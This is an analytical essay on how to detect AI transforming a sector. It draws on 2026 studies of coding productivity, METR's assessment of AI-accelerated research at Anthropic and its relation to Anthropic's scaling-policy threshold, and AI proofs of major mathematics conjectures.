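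METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Other developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. According to The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore*, METR published a survey in May instead.

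Turning down paid work to avoid coding by hand is good evidence that programmers value AI, but weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a company's own records, which don't depend on volunteers, to study 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and put no limit on their AI use. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

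To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better AI models or something else. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with use.

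The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than pull requests as a whole. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial.

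The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But developers can only undo a mistake that somebody notices, some mistakes take years to cause trouble, and people were reviewing a smaller share of pull requests. Pull requests across the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

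Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds — in data from 224 organisations — that

 people still review about 80% of the pull requests that show no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones is typically about eight percentage points lower, but the 2026 analysis finds no gap once it gives each contributor equal weight, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Human review is rarest, at under 30%, for "fleet operators", who produce code with many agents. AI reviewers haven't solved the problem either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because they have too many pull requests, and those who use it still struggle with the volume.

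### Where the gain disappears

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request. Because many apparent non-users may use AI privately, they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

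| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of the increase may come from people trying new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool unrelated to AI, also made 23% more commits. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves.

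Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. If human effort stays the same, and a stage receives *x* times as much material as before, its output rises by a factor of

*y* = (0.75/*x*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

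Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many changed files, and the observed figure was 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of changed files by only 59% and, after four more stages, the number of releases by about 9%.

The model is highly simplified, and agents have already done better than it predicts because they also help with later stages. The limit will therefore rise if AI gets better at reviewing, testing and integrating code. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises looking for where people spend too much of their time and seeing whether AI can help there.

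Finished software also needs users. Before early 2025, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month; in April 2026, about 100,000 did. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores.

During 2025 the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Some of the extra apps may still have been useful. If the share was still 86% for the April 2026 apps, about 14,000 of them would have reached ten ratings, compared with roughly 6,000 to 10,000 per month previously. The new apps may be worse on average, or they may be competing for the same limited attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data exclude software that companies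 write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

### How representative are the fast rewrites?

The cost of some individual projects has fallen much further. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. The 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Dozens of copies of Claude translated the rest. Two other copies checked each file, seeing only the new code and looking for reasons it was wrong.

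Sumner estimates that the job would have taken a small team a full year by hand. If that means three people working 230 days each, doing it in 11 days of one person's time saved 98% of the labor. Even if follow-up work brought the total to 110 days, the saving would be 84%.

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, producing more than 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that people reviewed the work and that GitHub kept shipping releases throughout. If all the code arrived in the project's 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, about a hundred times the median at the company studied by He and colleagues. The reviewers must have relied heavily on automated tests. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer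 and $120,000 of AI use, which works out to an AI cost of about 15 cents a line, excluding pay.

Rewrites are unusually well suited to AI because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks that worked in either language. Most software projects instead begin with people working out what they want, and many older systems have few tests. The companies also had reasons to publicise their success. Sumner works at Anthropic and used an unreleased model, and GitHub sells Copilot. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar rewrite at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Companies are less likely to write about rewrites that failed.

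AI also didn't replace a year of work that these companies would otherwise have paid for. Sumner didn't think a year without visible improvements was realistic, and *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of that size as unaffordable before agents.

Microsoft once advertised a goal of having one engineer translate a million lines of code in a month, which *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls dangerously naive. Bun's rewrite exceeded that pace. The warning still seems sound for the old government and financial systems it mainly concerns, especially since AI helped little with older code in the study by He and colleagues.

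### What does spending on coding agents measure?

GitHub Copilot had 1.8 million paying users in October 2024 and was writing half of its users' code, according to *Lessons Learned From Building GitHub Copilot(s)* (Aftandilian, 2024). Subscriber counts and AI's share of the code have become less useful measures since then, because one programmer can now use many times as much AI as another.

At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose twentyfold in nine months, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times over the same period, so the AI bill for each pull request went from under $2 to about $19. That is still small next to a programmer's pay, so spending could keep growing quickly even if the extra results were modest.

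The revenue of companies that sell coding agents is the total of this spending across their customers. It is probably the best single measure of how much programmers rely on agents, but it also rises when prices rise or people use AI wastefully. The Next Web reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of AI use. Such a leaderboard rewards employees for spending more on AI, whether or not they finish more software.

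### Which measures moved first, and has AI transformed software?

| Measure | When it changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI coding tools | From 2021–22 | 1.8 million paying Copilot users by October 2024 |
| Commits by adopters | From 2022 | 36% with autocomplete, about 180% with all tools |
| Merged pull requests across GitHub | Early 2025 | Well above the earlier trend |
| New iPhone apps | During 2025 | At least doubled by April 2026 |
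| Spending per developer at one company | From July 2025, when records begin | 20 times higher by April 2026 |
| Pull requests per developer at that company | Mostly early 2026 | Doubled |
| Releases by adopters | Gradually, in the months after adoption | About 30% |
| Total early use of new apps | No rise by early 2026 | None |

The order is only approximate, because the records cover different groups and start at different times. Better models can affect coding within weeks. Among Claude Code's earliest adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release, but so few developers still worked without AI that the comparison was imprecise. Jobs for young programmers also began to decline early, although the cause is disputed.

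By the working definition, AI had probably not transformed software by early 2026. If developers worked the same hours and published 30% more releases, labour per release fell by 23%. They would have had to publish twice as many releases to halve it. This test is rough because releases vary in size, but they are the closest measure of finished output in these studies.

The evidence from pull requests is more favourable. At the company that doubled them, labour per pull request fell by 52% if AI caused the whole increase, and by 32% on the more cautious estimate. The first figure would barely meet the definition if a pull request were a finished product, but it is only a step towards a finished product. The company also had an unlimited AI budget and many new projects, so most others have probably gained less.

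Translating a well-tested program into another language may already have passed the threshold. The rest of the sector could be closer to it than these figures show, because the release data end in December 2025 and AI models have improved greatly since then. But according to Narayanan, companies were still shipping only moderately faster in September 2026.

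## How can one tell whether AI research is being automated?

AI companies are also software companies, and their researchers rely heavily on coding agents. But automating AI research could matter far more than automating other software work, because better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI. General AI might therefore arrive soon after AI transformed this one sector. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

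Automating AI research would shorten every other early warning. Suppose test scores in a sector normally rise four years before the labour needed per unit of output halves, with three years for the models to improve and one for firms to reorganise. If AI progress doubles in speed and firms still take a year to reorganise, the warning shrinks to two and a half years. At ten times the speed, it is about 16 months.

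The effect on other sectors also depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some participants found it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*). Others expected it to need new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, AI companies could automate their own research some time before AI changed much in fields such as materials science.

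### Tasks automated, labour uplift and acceleration

An AI company might report that AI does three quarters of its research tasks, that its researchers get four times as much done, or that its models improve 1.4 times as fast, and all three could be true of the same team.

A hypothetical team takes 100 days to find and confirm one improvement to a model. It spends 60 of those days waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips, and the other 40 on 20 human tasks of two days each. If AI takes over 15 of the tasks and finishes them almost instantly, it has automated 75% of the tasks and cut the human work from 40 days to 10, a labour uplift of 4x. But each improvement still takes 70 days, so progress is only 1.43 times as fast as before.

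| Share of tasks automated | Human work per improvement | Labour uplift | Total time per improvement | Acceleration of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 days | 1x | 100 days | 1x |
| 50% | 20 days | 2x | 80 days | 1.25x |
| 75% | 10 days | 4x | 70 days | 1.43x |
| 90% | 4 days | 10x | 64 days | 1.56x |
| 100% | None | Unlimited | 60 days | 1.67x |

At 50% automation, the team needs half as much human work per improvement, but progress is only a quarter faster. Automating 90% of the tasks instead of 75% multiplies the labour uplift by 2.5 but makes progress only 9% faster. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. AI research could therefore meet the working definition of a transformed sector without any dramatic change in AI itself.

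Real teams are less rigid. Researchers with time to spare can choose experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first or write code that uses the chips better. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. The waiting time in the example might fall too, though perhaps not by much if the extra experiments compete for the same chips.

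### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by mid-August such agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour at the company, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. This had risen to $2,400 by the time of a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

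As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent may spend a day on something a person would have done in an hour, or that nobody would have bothered to do. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August. But the company's computing power had grown significantly, so some of the increase may have come from extra chips.

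The fall in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is more convincing evidence. OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other channel staffed by people that has taken up the difference. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Presumably nobody was rewarded for asking fewer questions, and answering them used to take skilled people's time, though troubleshooting is only a small part of research.

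OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models. The Rundown AI's headline *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) is easy to misread because the 46% covers only work that researchers chose to delegate. If they delegated 30 of every 100 tasks of this length, agents would complete about 14 of the 100.

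The success rate can also change because researchers give agents different tasks. Researchers may learn which tasks suit an agent, which raises the rate even if the agents are no better. They may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which holds the rate down. Retesting agents on a fixed set of tasks every few months would separate these effects from real gains in ability.

Longer tasks still need supervision. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and expects that work to become the main bottleneck.

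### How much more do researchers get done?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what researchers get done.

Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code makes sense only if projects can use more code than before. For example, if a researcher's output is the square root of the product of code and other work, a researcher who produces eight times the code with the same amount of other work has 2.8 times the output.

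This assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and that code has not become wordier. The software data from Demirer and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose by only 30%. A commenter on Kwa's note also suggests that a team may test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

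Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. The staff voted with emoji, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR had already found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial also misjudged AI's effect on their work, thinking it saved them time when it slowed them down.

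### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't easily see whether AI progress is accelerating, because companies may use their newest models internally for months before anyone else can test them. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

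Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method common in educational testing, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public data overlap so little that the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's own.

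| Estimate | Speed of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | About 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The 1.7x figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models makes a lasting change more plausible.

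The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how difficulty is assumed to be distributed across tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure across all developers is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate Anthropic's recent progress, or rival companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Models also score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests.

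Even a real acceleration in AI progress may not come from automation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. An alarm set to go off at a 90% speedup would have gone off then, even though the speedup probably came from a new way of training models.

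The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. The redacted material included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

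Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These are weaknesses, but outsiders at least examined the company's data, which nobody had done for the materials-research paper before it spread.

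### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

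If AI research is now progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would add the other 0.8. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, the same 80% share would mean that AI adds just 0.24 to a rate of 1.06.

The index doesn't count labour, either. If Anthropic's research staff had also doubled, each unit of progress would still take as much labour as before. Even that might be an achievement, since later improvements are often harder to find. Outsiders would need data on research hours as well as the index to tell whether AI has transformed AI research by the working definition.

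In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the acceleration to the labour uplift behind it. Capabilities depend on both computing power for training and algorithms that make better use of it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from better algorithms. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubts about the speed-up and its cause.

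Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10x, which she calls very uncertain.

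That is close to the 12x in the Slack polls, but the match is weak support because the answer depends heavily on how progress is assumed to grow with labour. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would need an uplift of about 4x if progress grows with labour to the power 0.7, about 6x if the power is 0.5, and about 21x if it is 0.3. Labour and experiments might also be much poorer substitutes than Cotra assumes. With equal weights and the elasticity of substitution of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, even unlimited labour would make progress only 26% faster, so AI labour could not explain a doubling.

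The answer also depends on how much algorithms contributed in the past. If they supplied 80% of earlier progress, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If the speed of algorithmic improvement scales with the square root of labour, that implies a starting labour uplift of about 5x, near the bottom of Cotra's range.

### Could better data settle the dispute over runaway progress?

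Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence could show in advance whether AI progress will explode or plateau. Workshop participants on both sides could explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one person might see a lack of general intelligence, while another might see a problem with the software around the model that better tools would soon fix. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, someone who expects rapid progress will expect the rest to follow. A sceptic may reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that the others are fundamentally different.

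AI progress will accelerate if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Suppose that doubling AI's abilities takes 12 months. If the improved AI then needs nine months for the next doubling, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 48 months. Some physical limit would stop this, but progress could be enormous first. If new ideas become harder to find too quickly, the next doubling might instead take 15 months and the one after that nearly 19. Progress would then slow down even if AI did all the research. Toner and colleagues call the first outcome an "explosion" and the second a "fizzle".

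People could remain central to AI research in two ways. In the first, AI never automates certain tasks, and those tasks limit the pace of progress, as Amdahl's law describes. In the second, called an "expanding pie", progress may still be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Tests of AI's research skills could give earlier warning than company records, but they are weakest for the skills that matter most. Toner and colleagues rank research work in levels, from engineering and running experiments up to proposing ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they think clear evidence of progress there may come only shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how quickly AI advances through the lower levels instead. OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between levels, since agents write plenty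 of code but do very little high-level planning.

Toner and colleagues are probably right that no single figure could settle the question, but a series of measurements might narrow down the answer. If labour uplift keeps rising while progress hardly speeds up, as in the last rows of the invented team's table, the likely reason is a bottleneck. If both keep rising, the evidence for an explosion is stronger. Companies could also record how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, which shows how far they trust AI's judgement. However, an explosion could be well under way before there are enough measurements to recognise it.

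*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some forecasters shortened their timelines after the assessment, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

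### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety precautions to what the company's models can do, includes a measure of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company crosses a threshold when two conditions hold. It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

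Anthropic's threshold has several features of a good alarm. The company set the size of the change, the baseline and the required cause before it knew the result, so it can't easily dismiss a doubling as unimportant later. The threshold also measures progress itself, which is harder to inflate than agent hours or lines of code.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. This reading is reasonable because METR's overall estimate is about 2x, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But the public evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic has met the threshold. The index estimate of 1.9x is just below the line, with an interval that extends well to either side. METR also used the average rate of progress from March 2024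 to October 2025 as its baseline, and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much could have been higher or lower than that.

The threshold has already proved hard to apply promptly. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. According to Brinsa, a private version gave this estimate with less certainty. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view 16 weeks later, enough time for 32 weeks' worth of progress at twice the old pace.

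Anthropic also controls most of the evidence about whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it has mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was preparing to go public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Fast progress might please investors but also bring costly restrictions. An outside group with regular access could make the judgement more credible.

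A lower threshold for less burdensome responses would help too. For example, an estimate of 1.5x could trigger an outside audit, and an estimate of 2x could trigger stronger safeguards. The bottom of the confidence interval in METR's main analysis is 1.5x, so the audit would already be due.

The response to crossing the threshold must also cover more than one model. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

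## What gave warning that mathematics was about to change?

Mathematics is a good field for testing early warnings after the fact, because mathematicians publish their results and computers can check many of the proofs. AI companies keep much of the evidence about their own research private. Between May and November 2026, AI settled five famous problems in mathematics.

### Five results in six months

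- The unit distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 May, as Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved it. More pairs are possible than the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed.
- The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map scales every tiny region by the same factor, another polynomial map can undo it. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5.
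- The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that they can "blow up", which means that speeds in the fluid become infinite.
- The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so a fast method almost certainly doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the AI proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI released it on 6 October, the date of OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced a large batch of results.
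- The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spaced. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof with Claude in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day, and every checker accepted it.

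### Which signals came first?

The table gives the approximate lead time of each earlier signal, in months.

| Signal | Date | Before unit distance | Before Navier–Stokes | Before Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves 19% of FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | April 2025 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| AI improves on 23 of 67 known results | November 2025 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
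| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Jacobian conjecture | July 2026 | – | 2 | 4 |
| Partial result on the Riemann zeros | August 2026 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | By 19 October 2026 | – | – | 1 |

Tests gave the longest warning. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems. Those in Tiers 1 to 3 typically take an expert hours or days, and those in Tier 4 take weeks or months. The best score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, then stayed there until at least November. Judged by that score alone, progress stalled less than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof.

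The clearest signal from Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, came too late to warn of AI's progress on open problems. In September 2025, AI was solving under 10% of the tier's problems. GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining one around 12 September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. That was four days after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

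*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad, a mathematics contest for school students. But nobody had agreed on the Olympiad or FrontierMath score at which AI should start solving open problems. The long lead times attributed to these signals come from choosing the signals with hindsight.

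AI's help with smaller problems was a warning that came closer to the change. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, so the advance was in how many one system could produce. The team had tried all 67 problems by late May 2025 but didn't publish until November, so outsiders got the warning about half a year late.

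The early signs for Navier–Stokes conflicted. In November 2025, Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* reported significant progress on the problem. In February 2026, three mathematicians argued in a preprint that such work might be nowhere near a solution, because it assumed the fluid spins around a central axis. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* featured their doubts prominently. Their objection was to one method, and OpenAI's agents, which ran on a general model, still solved the problem.

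In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been fair as mathematics, since a proof about two thirds of the zeros needn't lead to one about all of them. But the result was also evidence of what AI could do, and it came 102 days before the full proof. By mid-October AI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might have been.

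### Had progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of AI ability. For each, Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier data, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Three measures had clearly accelerated: Epoch's general index, the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests, and an index built from several mathematics tests.

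Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well, so the data couldn't show whether progress had moved to a new steady rate or would go on accelerating.

The pace changed in 2024, but Epoch didn't publish the study until 16 April 2026, 34 days before the unit distance result. By then, most of the possible warning time had passed.

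The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. Epoch cautions that the other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and that progress may not have sped up in fields where checking is harder. The acceleration was therefore a reason to expect change in mathematics, but a poor basis for predicting it in law or management.

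AI performance can differ even between programming and mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

### How did the forecasts turn out?

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and Riemann, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The panel's report, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), covers 277 experts. The last column shows the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a forecaster with an outstanding record who also works on the panel. His forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us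 Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Solved by the end of | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 80% |

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 51 weeks after the survey closed. The median expert had thought such a proof only somewhat more likely than not to appear within 15 years.

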